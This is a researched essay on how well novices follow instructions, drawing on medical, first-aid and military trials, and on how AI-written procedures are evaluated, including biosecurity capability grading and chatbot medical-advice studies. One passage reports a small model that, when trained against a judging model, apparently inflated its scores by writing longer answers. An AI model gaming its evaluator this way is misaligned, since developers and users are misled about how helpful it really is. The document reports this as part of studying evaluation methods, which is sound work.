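Predictions based on standard times for skilled work can miss both which product takes longer to assemble and how long assembly takes. Factory planners make these predictions by adding up fixed times for movements such as reaching and grasping. This method predicted equal assembly times for the two products in *Effect of Product Structure on Manual Assembly Performance*. When 24 people each assembled one of the products, the one with a hierarchical structure took significantly longer than the one with a vertical structure, and actual times were much higher than predicted. The fixed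 times cover hand movements, but beginners may also spend much of their time working out where parts belong. The experiment found no measurable effect of having instructions, though with so few people it could easily have missed one.

A difficulty measure based only on the task gives the same score for assembling a wardrobe whether a carpenter or a surgeon is doing it. Kieras and Bovair avoided this by counting only the rules in a procedure that the learner did not already know, and this count explained 69% of the variation in training time. To use this measure, someone has to find out what the learner knows.

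### From trained operators to novices

As with the guessed failure rates for the dripping tap, these methods are better at comparing steps or designs than at predicting how many novices will succeed. For example, the NRC guide considers replacing a control room's chart recorder with a digital display and using a graph that is easier to read. It estimates that the two changes together would reduce the chance of failure from 7.3% to 4.2%. Both figures may be wrong, but the changes would probably make failure less likely.

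Predicted success rates are much less trustworthy. In Duggan and Payne's video-recorder experiment, students who read one step at a time made errors on about 4% of steps at their first attempt. At that error rate, only about 13% would complete 50 critical steps with no chance of recovery, compared with 61% at THERP's 1% error rate. The comparison is rough because the students' errors included choosing the wrong button as well as skipping steps. Still, an evaluator who applied the nuclear error rate to novices could overestimate their success rate by a factor of about five.

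The ranking of steps by risk can change with a person's training. By SPAR-H's figures, a trained person making an "obvious" diagnosis, such as whether glue has dried, has a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%. A moderately complex action, such as hanging the wardrobe door, has a rate of 0.001 × 2 = 0.2%, so the door is riskier. Low training multiplies the glue rate by ten and the door rate by three, which makes the glue riskier, at 1% against 0.6%. The glue rate would be higher still if the diagnosis were not obvious to someone who has never used glue. An evaluator who can test only a few steps on novices should include the judgments that experts consider too easy to mention.

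## Trials of untrained people doing real tasks from instructions

The error rates in reliability handbooks are for trained staff. The best figures on novices come from medicine and first aid, where people often have to take tablets, stop bleeding or test their own blood without a professional present. Researchers have watched several thousand untrained people attempt such tasks from written or spoken instructions. Success rates ranged from about 20% to nearly 100%, and differences in wording explain only part of that range.

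### Repeating a label and counting the pills

In 2003 and 2004, Terry Davis and colleagues showed five labelled prescription bottles to 395 patients at three American clinics and asked how they would take each medicine. According to Lin (2007), in *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions*, a correct answer had to give the dose, timing and duration. Of the 1,975 answers, 374 (19%) were wrong. Only about 3% of these came from people who admitted they couldn't read, and more than half were dose errors. MDedge's *Low Literacy Limits Label Comprehension* gives the example of a child's antibiotic measured in tablespoons instead of teaspoons, which would triple the dose.

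According to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*, 46.3% of patients got at least one of the five labels wrong. If the errors had been independent, at least 65% would have done so, so errors clustered in some patients, as they did among the wardrobe builders earlier. Even among patients with adequate literacy, 37.7% misunderstood at least one label.

Davis's team then tested whether patients could act on what they had read by asking those who correctly stated the instruction for guaifenesin, a cough medicine, to count out one day's pills. MDedge reports that 84% of patients stated the instruction correctly. The share who counted out the right number was 80% for patients with adequate literacy, 63% for marginal literacy and 35% for low literacy. Lin's account implies that these three percentages include only patients who had stated the instruction correctly. Even if they include all patients,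 they average about 67%, so roughly one patient in six could state the instruction but couldn't count out the right number of pills.

The count is an imperfect test of whether someone would take medicine correctly. A person may fail to work out that two tablets twice a day makes four and still take two in the morning and two at night. The researchers accepted that they might have measured numeracy more than reading, and they didn't observe what anyone did at home. In an editorial, Dean Schillinger objected that they hadn't accounted for patients' eyesight or cognitive function, either of which could explain some of the link with literacy. He still thought misunderstanding might be more common in an ordinary practice than in the study, because ordinary patients are older and take more medicines.

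Wording was part of the problem. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Health Literacy and Prescribing* describes a similar test with the instruction "take two pills by mouth twice daily". Four pills were counted out by 37% of patients with limited health literacy and 71% of the others. When the label said to take two with breakfast and two with dinner, the figures rose to 76% and 92%. Both versions called for four pills, so poor arithmetic can't explain all the errors.

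The three doctors who judged whether Davis's patients had stated the instructions correctly disagreed about 147 of the answers, although the labels were only about a line long.

### A tourniquet and a card

A tourniquet is a strap that squeezes an injured limb until blood stops flowing through it. The user tightens the usual kind by twisting a rod called a windlass. Goralnick, Chaudhary and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of instructional interventions for hemorrhage control readiness for laypersons*, randomly assigned 465 people at a Massachusetts sports stadium to different kinds of help. NEJM Journal Watch describes the test as a simulated amputation in which everyone had a bleeding-control kit and two of the groups also had instructions to use on the spot.

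| Help | People | Correct application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 16% |
| Card with diagrams and text | 117 | 19.6% |
| Audio instructions with diagrams | 122 | 23% |
| One-hour course with hands-on practice | 122 | 88% |

People given the card or the audio kit did not do significantly better than people given neither. One reason is that more than half of them didn't use the aid as intended, so the low scores don't show how well someone would do by following the card carefully. But improper use is unlikely to fully explain the low scores. If 45% of the audio group used the kit properly and accounted for all of the group's seven-point gain, their own gain would be 7 / 0.45, or about 16 points, which would bring their success rate to roughly 32%.

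Everyone in the other groups took the course afterwards. When the researchers retested 303 people three to nine months later, 54.5% could still apply the tourniquet. About a third of the original participants didn't return, and those who did may have been more motivated. Still, an hour of practice months earlier seems to have helped more than instructions at the scene.

Printed help looks more effective in other trials. *Efficacy of publicly accessible tourniquets* (Bordonaro, Negro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten trials with 1,869 laypeople. With the standard windlass tourniquet, 16–20% succeeded without help, 22–70% with cards, makers' instructions or audio, and 88–92% after formal training. Even among people given the maker's instructions for this tourniquet, 22% succeeded in one trial and about 70% in another.

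The trials used different dummies, and some researchers tested tightness by measuring pressure while others checked whether they could slip their fingers under the strap. A model lower leg that ends in a stump may also make it more obvious where the strap goes than a full-sized body does. These differences could easily be larger than the effect of a good card, so it is much safer to compare results within a trial than between trials.

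### Four defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator gives an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping effectively. The user sticks two pads on the person's chest, and the device analyses the heart rhythm and indicates whether to give a shock. In 1999, Gundry and colleagues had 15 American sixth-graders, aged about 11 or 12, try one on a dummy. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock, compared with 67 seconds for paramedics and other ambulance staff. Contemporary Pediatrics' *The Shocking Truth* reports no significant difference between the groups in where they placed the pads or whether they stood clear.

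The children did receive brief instructions on how to remove the pads and where to put them, according to CBS News. Adults often get these steps wrong.

In *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders*, Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues (2004) sent 64 adults, one at a time, into a room with a clothed dummy and one of four defibrillators. The adults knew what the device was for, but had only its pictures and spoken prompts as instructions.

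| Device | Pads on bare skin | Pads too close together | Shock delivered | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips HeartStart OnSite | 100% | 6% | 14 of 14 | 99 seconds |
| Zoll AED Plus | 50% | 11% | 7 of 16 | 210 seconds |
| Cardiac Science Powerheart | 56% | 0% | 12 of 16 | 132 seconds |
| Medtronic CR Plus | 100% | 56% | 14 of 14 | 93 seconds |

With the Zoll and Cardiac Science devices, some people never opened the packet of pads, and others left the plastic liner on. Five Zoll users stuck the pads on the dummy's clothes. Andre and colleagues blame nearly all the trouble across the devices on five design faults: some devices had to be switched on by hand, had parts that came loose, gave minimal instructions that left much for the user to infer, lacked a picture showing both pads, or didn't talk the user through placing them. The Philips device used sensors to detect what the user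 was doing and matched its spoken prompts to it. With the other three, the prompts often described a different step from the one the user was on.

Philips paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, which is a reason to be careful about the ranking. The counting also favoured some devices. Three Powerheart users left a liner on a pad but still got a shock command, because the liner has small holes. The researchers counted these as successes, though they thought the shock would probably be severely weakened. Counting them as failures would lower the Powerheart's success rate from 75% to 56%. The researchers also left out three people, one with the Philips device and two with the Medtronic, whose misplaced pads produced no usable signal from the dummy. Counting those as failures would lower the Philips score from 100% to 93% and the Medtronic score from 100% to 88%.

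The Medtronic result is the most instructive because it shows that counting shocks alone can miss serious errors in pad placement. Everyone in a valid trial delivered a shock quickly, but 9 of the 16 users had put the pads so close together that less of the current might pass through the heart.

A larger study used a training version of the same Medtronic device. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 German medical students at the start of their first year. Without instruction, 95.8% delivered a shock and 85.6% placed the pads correctly. After a 15-minute lecture a week later, correct placement rose to 92.8% and the average time fell from 81 to 57 seconds. The students had by then used the device once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the lecture alone. They were also young and interested in medicine, and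 12% had already trained as nurses or ambulance staff.

Beckers and colleagues accepted a pad if it covered at least half of the target area. Stricter standards produce very different figures. In *Defibrillation pad placement accuracy among Advanced Life Support instructors*, instructors placed only a fifth to a third of pads correctly. A novice's failure by that standard is weak evidence of inexperience, since most instructors would fail too.

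### What the device does for the user

People in both the tourniquet and the defibrillator trials had spoken or printed guidance. The trials differed mainly in how much of the task the equipment left people to do.

A defibrillator makes the diagnosis, which Rasmussen's account suggests would be the hardest part for a novice. Its prompts give one step at a time, a format that reduced errors on first attempts in the video-recorder experiment. If a pad isn't making contact, the device doesn't advise a shock, which gives the user a chance to notice and fix it. The user's remaining work is mostly opening a packet and sticking things down, which adults have done many times.

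A standard tourniquet does none of this. The user has to decide where the strap goes, pull out the slack, twist the rod and judge when it is tight enough. A card can describe the twisting, but a first-time user doesn't know how much force it takes. A basic dummy doesn't bleed, so the user can't see whether more turning is needed. The trials may understate what people could do in a real emergency, where they could see the bleeding stop. They could also overstate it, because people in a simulation aren't frightened.

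The errors that remain with defibrillators fit the same explanation. The device can detect a pad that isn't touching skin, but it can't reliably detect one in the wrong place, and even the fastest users made placement errors. A person who can see the pads may be able to help. In *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, people guided over a video call attached the pads better than people guided over an ordinary call or not guided at all. Both kinds of call helped people switch the device on. However, most participants had some earlier training in resuscitation.

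A redesigned tourniquet provides a more direct test. It has a strap that clicks and tightens like a seat belt, a knob instead of a rod, and lights and audio that guide the user and give feedback on pressure. *Blood Vessel Occlusion by the Layperson Audiovisual Assist Tourniquet (LAVA TQ)* (Goolsby, Dacuyan-Faucher and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier trial, 93% of untrained people applied it successfully to an artificial limb, compared with 22% for the standard tourniquet. In the 2023 study, medical professionals put both kinds on 21 volunteers and stopped the blood flow every time.

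An expert who tried the two tourniquets would therefore have found them equally good at stopping blood flow, and the 71-point difference appeared only when novices used them.

### Home tests

Home HIV tests require delicate handling and give the user little help. Depending on the kit, the user pricks a finger or swabs the gums, transfers the sample, waits, and reads the result.

In *Acceptability, feasibility, and accuracy of blood-based HIV self-testing*, researchers observed 2,399 people in Ho Chi Minh City each using one of four finger-prick kits. The test gave 90.8% of them an interpretable result, with rates from 87% to 97% depending on the kit. The common error was misusing the lancet, the small blade that draws the blood, with two kits, and transferring the blood into the test incorrectly with a third. More than a third of participants asked the observer for help, so people alone at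 home would probably do worse.

The rate of invalid results in HIV self-testing seems to vary widely between studies. The review *Acceptability of HIV self-testing* cites a study in Spain in which 99% of results were valid, and reports that the figure fell to 92% when staff left out the demonstration. In a study from Singapore, 54.4% of results were invalid, largely because users failed to transfer the sample correctly. *Which user errors matter during HIV self-testing?* reports that almost half the results were invalid among men in China who tested themselves without help. *Reliability of HIV rapid diagnostic tests for self-testing* lists a study in which users had direct assistance and only 2 of 264 tests were invalid.

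The critical step also depends on the kit. The Chinese men who pricked their fingers made most of their errors while collecting blood, whereas those who used oral fluid made most of theirs while testing the sample. Earlier experience of HIV testing didn't obviously help, which is less surprising if the earlier test used a different kit or was done by a nurse.

Users can depart from an HIV self-test's instructions and still get a valid result. In *HIV self-test performance among female sex workers in Kampala, Uganda*, 104 women took an oral test with no help beyond the maker's pictures and text, and only 33% completed all the key steps. But in *Feasibility and robustness of an oral HIV self-test in a rural community*, a South African study, untrained users' tests identified 99% of infected people and gave no false positives. The people and settings differed, so it isn't clear how many of the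 Ugandan women would have got a valid result. Scoring every step as equally important would still probably have made the South African users look less successful than they were.

A valid test is useful only if the person reads it correctly. The Ugandan women also interpreted used tests, and they mistook more than a fifth of the negative ones for positive and 8% of the positive ones for negative. In South Africa, only 3.5% of users misread or misinterpreted the result. If 90.8% of users get a readable test, as in Vietnam, a 3.5% reading error leaves about 88% with the right answer, while a 20% reading error leaves about 73%. These figures mix different kits and countries, but they show how much errors in a seemingly minor step can lower a procedure's success rate.

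Home COVID-19 tests use a nasal swab instead of the finger prick used in HIV tests, but users still have to transfer a sample, wait and read a line. They could plausibly make the same kinds of error, although the HIV error rates may not apply.

### Aircraft maintenance from a booklet

Research by the US military kept the equipment the same, so it is the best counterexample to the idea that good equipment matters more than good text, which the evidence so far might suggest.

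By the late 1960s, the Air Force wanted to get more work out of technicians in their first term of service. It developed "job performance aids", procedures that spell out a maintenance task so fully that the technician has almost nothing to decide. In a review summarised in Training Research Abstracts (1970), John Foley reported that the method could cover all electronic maintenance, including troubleshooting. One experiment used high school students with only 12 hours of preparation.

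In a test on the C-141A transport aircraft, experienced and inexperienced technicians worked from such guides, while a control group of experienced technicians worked in their normal way. After initial practice, both groups with guides could do the jobs without errors and as quickly as the control group. The inexperienced technicians did as well as the experienced ones when both used the guides. Results did not differ significantly between booklet and audiovisual guides.

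Surgeons in the teaching studies left out most of their decisions, whereas these guides were an attempt to make the decisions in advance and record them. Inexperienced technicians got no more help from the aircraft than anyone else did, so the guides presumably account for much of the result.

These results don't show that a complete enough text would let anyone service an aircraft. Many of the inexperienced Air Force technicians were probably not novices in the sense used here, since they may already have known how to use the tools and read a technical diagram. They also reached error-free work only after the initial trials, which a person with one chance at a task doesn't get. In later interviews at Air Force maintenance sites, staff suggested that technicians still needed training to solve problems that standard procedures didn't cover.

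### What the successes share

The tasks with high success rates left few decisions to the user. The defibrillator diagnosed the heart rhythm, and the job guides gave technicians decisions that had been worked out beforehand. Users also tended to get each instruction when they needed it, and they found out about many errors while they could still fix them. They had usually made the necessary hand movements before. When a task needed an unfamiliar movement, such as twisting a windlass or using a lancet, far more people failed unless someone had shown them how or the maker had redesigned the equipment.

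A chatbot can supply some of this by making decisions in advance, giving one step at a time and describing what should happen next. If the user sends photographs, it may be able to spot a misplaced pad. But it can't turn a standard tourniquet into one that tightens like a seat belt, and its advice won't help a user who never looks at the phone, just as the cards at the stadium didn't help people who never read them.

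Differences between the trials make it hard to say how much each feature contributes. The participants ranged from medical students to patients who struggled to read. Some trials had an observer who answered questions, and others allowed no help. Success could mean a delivered shock, a well-placed pad or a valid result, and the choice of standard sometimes changed the success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

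The most serious problem is that the successful designs changed the equipment and the instructions together. The trial of the redesigned tourniquet tested only two of the four combinations of equipment and instructions needed to separate their effects.

| | Ordinary printed instructions | Lights, audio and pressure feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard strap and rod | 22% | Not tested |
| Seat-belt strap and knob | Not tested | 93% |

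A talking phone could provide most of the benefit if the guidance alone would have raised the standard tourniquet's rate to 80%, but the new strap and knob are essential if the rate would have stayed near 22%. The stadium trial supports the second possibility, since audio instructions with the standard tourniquet produced a rate of only 23%. But that audio couldn't tell people whether the strap was tight enough, and many of them didn't use the audio as intended. The comparison of defibrillators also can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the hardware, because the four devices differed in their pads, packets and switches as well as in their prompts.

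## Scoring a model's written procedure on paper

Trials with untrained people are slow, and for a dangerous task they may be impossible to run ethically. Most evaluations of language models therefore have an expert or another model score the written procedure, and nobody carries it out.

### Questions about faulty protocols

A protocol is a written procedure for laboratory work. In the simplest tests, the model reads a published protocol that contains a deliberate error and has to identify what went wrong. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes one such test, ProtocolQA, which has 82 multiple-choice questions. The question writers alter or remove a step and describe a possible bad result, and the model picks the correction.

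Computers can easily score multiple-choice answers, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who worked on such tests for the British government, point out that open-ended questions give a much fuller picture. The options also make the test easier than real use, since a novice whose experiment has failed has no list of possible corrections to show the model. A model that guesses among four options scores 25% on average, and one that recognises the right correction might not have thought of it unaided.

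Newer tests don't give the model answers to choose from. For *LABBench2* (2026), experts plant one error that would cause a clear failure, and the model has to name the error. The prompt asks for a single error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. A long list of suggestions could also slow a novice down, since the students who tried many repairs on the toy cart took longer than the others and left about as many errors. *LabCompiler* (2026) requires the model to repair a whole protocol without damaging the sound parts, and some of the protocols contain real mistakes made by student competition teams. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols while using them.

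These questions are hard even for experts. For a test described in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists wrote 52 procedures from their own lab work and three questions about each. Twelve other experts took the test, and 36.4% was enough to reach the 80th percentile. A written account of a failed experiment may often leave several causes open, whereas an expert at the bench could look at the sample or repeat a step. No model in OpenAI's comparison reached 36.4%. On a different set of troubleshooting questions from the British government, the best models of late 2025 scored almost 90% higher than experts, who averaged 44% in biology.

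Such tests estimate only the earlier formula's *c*, the chance that the model's answer is correct, and only for questions that an expert has already worded clearly.

### The British ten-point scale

In December 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a method for scoring whole procedures. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain that the model gets a high-level goal and has to write detailed instructions for reaching it. A good answer runs to more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take an expert several hours to write. The evaluators also test whether the model can do better with follow-up questions, web searches and a hand-picked set of research papers.

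A second language model then grades the answer from 0 to 10, using a rubric written by experts. Each score adds requirements to those of the scores below it. The grader works upwards and stops at the first requirement the answer fails to meet. A score below five means the answer lacks a fundamental component and would not work without correction. A ten means it is almost certain to work if followed as described.

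The grader also awards partial credit, with one to four points for each item in the rubric. This distinguishes a poor answer from a good one that lacks the same component, but it can make a useless procedure look nearly finished. An answer that lacks one fundamental four-point item on a 30-point rubric could earn 87% in partial credit and still score only two out of ten. *BioPRM* (2026) similarly has a model judge every step separately and decide whether the whole protocol contains any substantive error. A 30-step protocol with one fatal error would have 97% of its steps right but fail as a whole.

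Pencharz and colleagues tried the method on a harmless task, the genetic modification of petunias. The grader rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the test, as feasible, meaning five or higher. Experts then regraded a small sample of answers that the grader had called feasible, and lowered the scores of more than 70%. Often the grader had accepted a generic description when the rubric required the answer to name a particular component. If o1-preview's answers resembled the sample and every downgrade took the score below five, about 26% of its answers would have been feasible. The true figure could be much higher, because the published account doesn't give the size of the downgrades.

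The experts applied the rubric as written, so they weren't necessarily right about what matters at the bench. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the component makes success much more likely. The name could be essential for a novice who has to order the component from a catalogue, but a technician who already has a suitable one in the freezer may not need it.

The Institute runs the grader ten times on each answer and takes the median score. This evens out random variation between runs, but if the grader is too lenient in all ten, the median is too lenient as well. Pencharz and colleagues also found that the grader sometimes credited an answer with information it didn't contain, could not check facts, and marked down valid approaches the rubric had left out.

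Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a better result from RAND in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. In preliminary tests, their grading model matched experts who scored answers with the same rubrics. They want a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also say their rubrics still need to account for the order of steps and for clarity, both of which a novice depends on heavily.

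### What the wet-lab check covered

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses two grading models to apply the ten-point scale to three tasks, one each from bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The Institute then had a selection of protocols tested in a wet lab to validate the rubric scores, and reports that they were feasible.

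To prevent misuse, the Institute withheld information about its methods for high-risk tasks. It also didn't name the models. In its published account of the laboratory check, the Institute didn't say how many protocols it tried, how it chose them, who carried them out, or whether any had scored below five. Keeping the procedures secret is reasonable, but a count of successes at each score would reveal little about how to do anything dangerous.

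Without those details, the check supports only the conclusion that some model-written protocols work in a laboratory. Suppose the Institute tried ten protocols that scored above five and all ten worked. If ten low-scoring protocols would also have worked because a skilled technician filled in what was missing, the score would not have predicted whether a protocol worked. We would also learn little about novices if the technician had filled gaps in the high-scoring protocols.

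### Critical failures in everyday instructions

Everyday tasks involve no such secrecy, so researchers can publish the instructions along with the scores. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) cite research that found users ask for how-to advice in about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations. They extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages and set aside 7,000 of them, on 14 topics from cooking to law, as a test. A model gets the goal, a list of the things needed and the number of steps, and has to write each step as one sentence.

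A judging model compares the generated procedure with the original and checks for a "critical failure", which is an omission, contradiction, severe vagueness or other fault bad enough to keep the reader from the goal or make the text unusable as instructions. One critical failure fails the whole answer, however good the other steps are. The definition therefore covers correctness and part of what makes instructions executable. In one comparison of seven models, GPT-5 scored highest, passing 68% of the tasks. A refusal counts as a failure, so the score partly depends on how often a model refuses.

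Chang and colleagues had three people label 200 answers and compared the judging models with the majority verdict.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One person, compared with the others | 84.7–88.5% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% |
| A small, freely available judging model | 80.5% |
| The lowest of five models tried as judges | 76.5% |

The best judging model agrees with people almost as often as they agree with each other. But agreement among people was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.593, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they also had to agree on where the first failure occurred, alpha dropped to 0.307. An evaluator could therefore put more trust in a verdict that a procedure will fail than in a claim about which step will cause the failure.

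The small judging model missed about 20% of the failures that people found and wrongly failed about 19% of the sound answers. If half of all answers contained a critical failure, about one in five of the answers it passed would contain one.

Pass rates also depend heavily on which model is the judge. One set of answers from a small model passed 38.5% of the time with the freely available judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate comparison of leading models, the choice of judge changed the scores but not the ranking. Like the nuclear error rates, these scores seem more useful for comparing procedures than for predicting how many people will succeed.

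Longer procedures did worse, with each extra step cutting the odds of passing by about 20% when the topic and relative length of the answer were held constant. At that rate, five extra steps would turn a 50% chance of passing into 25%. Chang and colleagues tested only procedures of 5 to 15 steps, so the 50-step wardrobe would be well outside that range.

### Details that later editors added

A judging model needs a standard to compare an answer with. One way to learn what instructions lack is to look at what people later added to them. The how-to site wikiHow lets anyone edit its guides and keeps every earlier version. *SemEval-2022 Task 7* (Roth, Anthonio and Sauer, 2023) used these histories to find words that editors had inserted to make an instruction clearer. In a guide to choosing a hair salon, for example, "Call and ask questions" became "Call the salon and ask questions".

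The researchers then had a language model suggest other words for the same gap and asked people how plausible each one was. If only one filler makes sense, readers will probably understand the step correctly. If two fillers make sense and mean different things, such as "the salon" and "each salon", some readers will probably act on the wrong one. The best of the competing systems sorted fillers into plausible, neutral and implausible with 68.9% accuracy. Its predictions could also identify gaps with several plausible fillers 75.2% of the time.

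In *A Computational Analysis of Vagueness in Revisions of Instructional Texts*, Debnath and Roth (2023) looked at vague verbs instead. They collected 41,615 edits in which the main verb changed, usually to a more specific one, as when "Get a flexible single cord" became "Purchase a flexible single cord". Given both versions, their model identified the revised one 78.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

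This is less useful for evaluation than it sounds, because an evaluator usually has only one version of a chatbot's answer. Many of the edits also make no practical difference. The model often confused pairs such as "Let your hair dry" and "Allow your hair to dry", which tell the reader to do the same thing. An edit shows that somebody preferred the new wording, even if nobody had failed with the old one.

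Both methods work within a sentence, so neither would detect that a plumber's instructions never mention turning off the water. They are better suited to steps that are present but leave a detail unspecified. The fill-in-the-blank test could be applied to a chatbot's answer without a revision history.

### One recipe, two scores

Chang and colleagues publish model-written procedures, including a slow-cooker recipe for spiced nuts with a crisp candy glaze. The table gives each step of the recipe two marks. The first is 1 if the step is correct as a competent cook would understand it. The second is 1 if someone who has never made candied nuts could carry out the step and tell when it was finished. The marks are judgments, and another scorer might change one or two.

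| Step in the model's recipe | Correct | Usable by a novice | Reason for any lost mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the nuts in the slow cooker | 1 | 1 | |
| Add melted butter, powdered sugar and spices | 1 | 0 | No amounts |
| Cook on low, stirring now and then, until the glaze thickens | 1 | 0 | No time, and nothing about the lid |
| Move the nuts to racks to cool and dry | 1 | 1 | |
| Cover the cooled nuts with waxed paper to keep them crisp | 0 | 1 | Loose paper won't keep them crisp |
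| Leave the glaze to set for several hours | 1 | 1 | |
| Make sure the nuts are dry and crisp | 1 | 0 | Nothing to do if they aren't |
| Serve | 1 | 1 | |
| **Total** | **7 of 8** | **5 of 8** | |

The recipe gets 88% for correctness and 63% for what a novice could do with it. Even the lower score is too high, because the third step decides whether the glaze turns crisp. In the original recipe, the cook starts on high with the lid on for 15 minutes, then switches to low with the lid off for two to three hours. Someone who has made candied nuts would probably take the lid off without being told. A novice may leave it on, trapping the steam, or stop as soon as the glaze looks thicker, which could be hours too early.

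This gap is easy to find with the fill-in-the-blank test. "Cook on low with the lid on" and "cook on low with the lid off" both sound plausible, but they could produce very different nuts.

The scores differ in the other direction for the waxed paper. A novice can follow that instruction, and although it achieves nothing, it doesn't harm the nuts. A scorer who counted only correct steps would deduct a mark for the paper but not for the lid.

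Chang and colleagues' judge failed the recipe for leaving out the cooking times and the settings for the heat and lid. Comparing the recipe with the original procedure would not reveal the missing amounts, because the procedure, as the researchers extracted it, has no amounts either.

The test's format may be partly to blame, since the model had to write exactly eight one-sentence steps. But the model used only one step for the cooking and five for what happens afterwards. The original also had eight steps, and it mentioned the lid.

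### Fluent and wordy answers

Scorers can miss serious faults in a procedure that reads well. In Chang and colleagues' pilot studies, some scorers treated every difference from the original as critical, while others overlooked obvious failures because the answer was coherent. Agreement among scorers was only 0.273, but it roughly doubled after the researchers improved the training, added examples and selected the three people who best understood the task. These scorers were ordinary people judging everyday tasks. Specialists also fill in missing steps from their own experience without noticing.

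Judging models tend to give longer procedures higher scores. When the researchers rewrote procedures in more words and tried not to add information, the scores could go up. The effect was much larger when they trained a small model to get better scores from the judge. The model passed 48.6% of the time when it was also rewarded for staying close to the original's length. Without that reward, its answers grew to about one and a half times that length and it passed 67.0% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5.

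Chang and colleagues think the small model was exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Some of the extra words may have been useful details, such as a cooking time, but the scores alone can't show how many. A developer who saw only the rise from 48.6% to 67.0% could easily conclude that the model had become much better at helping people.

### What paper scores are good for

Scoring on paper is cheap. Chang and colleagues spent about $15 to have GPT-5 judge 7,000 answers, or a fifth of a cent each. Having people label 200 answers cost $3,600, or $18 each. A study in which people carry out the task would cost far more. Pencharz and colleagues say that participants sometimes need weeks, and new models appear too often for evaluators to run such a study on each one. In 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* found few public, systematic attempts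 at such studies in working laboratories.

Evaluators can also repeat a paper test under nearly the same conditions. Commercial judging models change or disappear, but anyone can keep a copy of a freely available one and use it to score next year's answers. For dangerous procedures, scoring the text also avoids training volunteers to carry them out.

These are good reasons to keep scoring on paper, especially for comparing models and finding missing components. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, provided the rubric allows for other valid methods. If the text lacks something essential, anyone who follows it exactly will fail, whether expert or novice. The novice might still get the missing part by asking another question, which is why the British tests include follow-up prompts. A high score doesn't establish whether the novice can find the right part, make the movement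 or notice that something has gone wrong. Pencharz and colleagues accept that their scores may not predict who succeeds in a laboratory, because a text-based task involves no trial and error.

Adding a second mark for each step, as in the nut recipe, would take a judging model almost no extra computation. It would make evaluators consider the lid and the amounts, but finding out whether the second mark predicts success any better than the first would require novices to cook from recipes that score high and low on each.

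## Experiments in which people consult a model on screen

In some experiments, researchers give untrained people a model to consult, then score the answers or plans they write. The participants do no hands-on work. Researchers can also give the model the same problem on its own and compare the scores to estimate how much of the information in the model reaches the user.

### Ten medical scenarios

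Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, made this comparison using medical questions, which many people already ask chatbots. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that a scenario had happened to them at home, say what the condition might be, and decide what to do, such as treating it themselves or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control arm that could use any source they liked. Most of the control arm used a search engine.

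The figures for the control arm come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a model | 47% | about 43% |

The models made people worse at naming the condition and no better at deciding what to do. The second result is less surprising than the first, because the models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time. Even if people had repeated the models' advice perfectly, they would have done only about 13 percentage points better than the control group.

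Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the comparison with the models alone is "somewhat misleading", because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. Her objection is fair, since 94.9% is closer to what a skilled user gets by handing over the whole case than to the model's own performance. Elicitation means getting the best help a model can give, and on this reading the table compares good elicitation with ordinary elicitation.

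### What people left out and what they ignored

The model named at least one relevant condition in 65–73% of conversations, 22 to 30 points less often than when it was given the full scenario. People's final answers named one less often still, by at least another 30 to 38 points. These drops suggest that people lost at least as much by not using good advice as by not getting it. If some of them recognised the condition without the model's help, they used even less of its advice than the figures indicate.

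The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who asked about severe stomach pains but gave too little detail about where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones. The scenario included the missing details, but the participant apparently didn't realise they mattered.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the same headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache terrible, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The other said that it had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to get emergency help. A doctor would consider the sudden onset the most important detail in that description, but a novice has no particular reason to mention it.

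Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors had reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that in a typical test of a model, a clinician puts the case together before the model sees it. The same happens when an expert writes a troubleshooting question about a laboratory protocol. But a householder whose radiator valve releases no air has to decide for themselves whether to mention the boiler's pressure.

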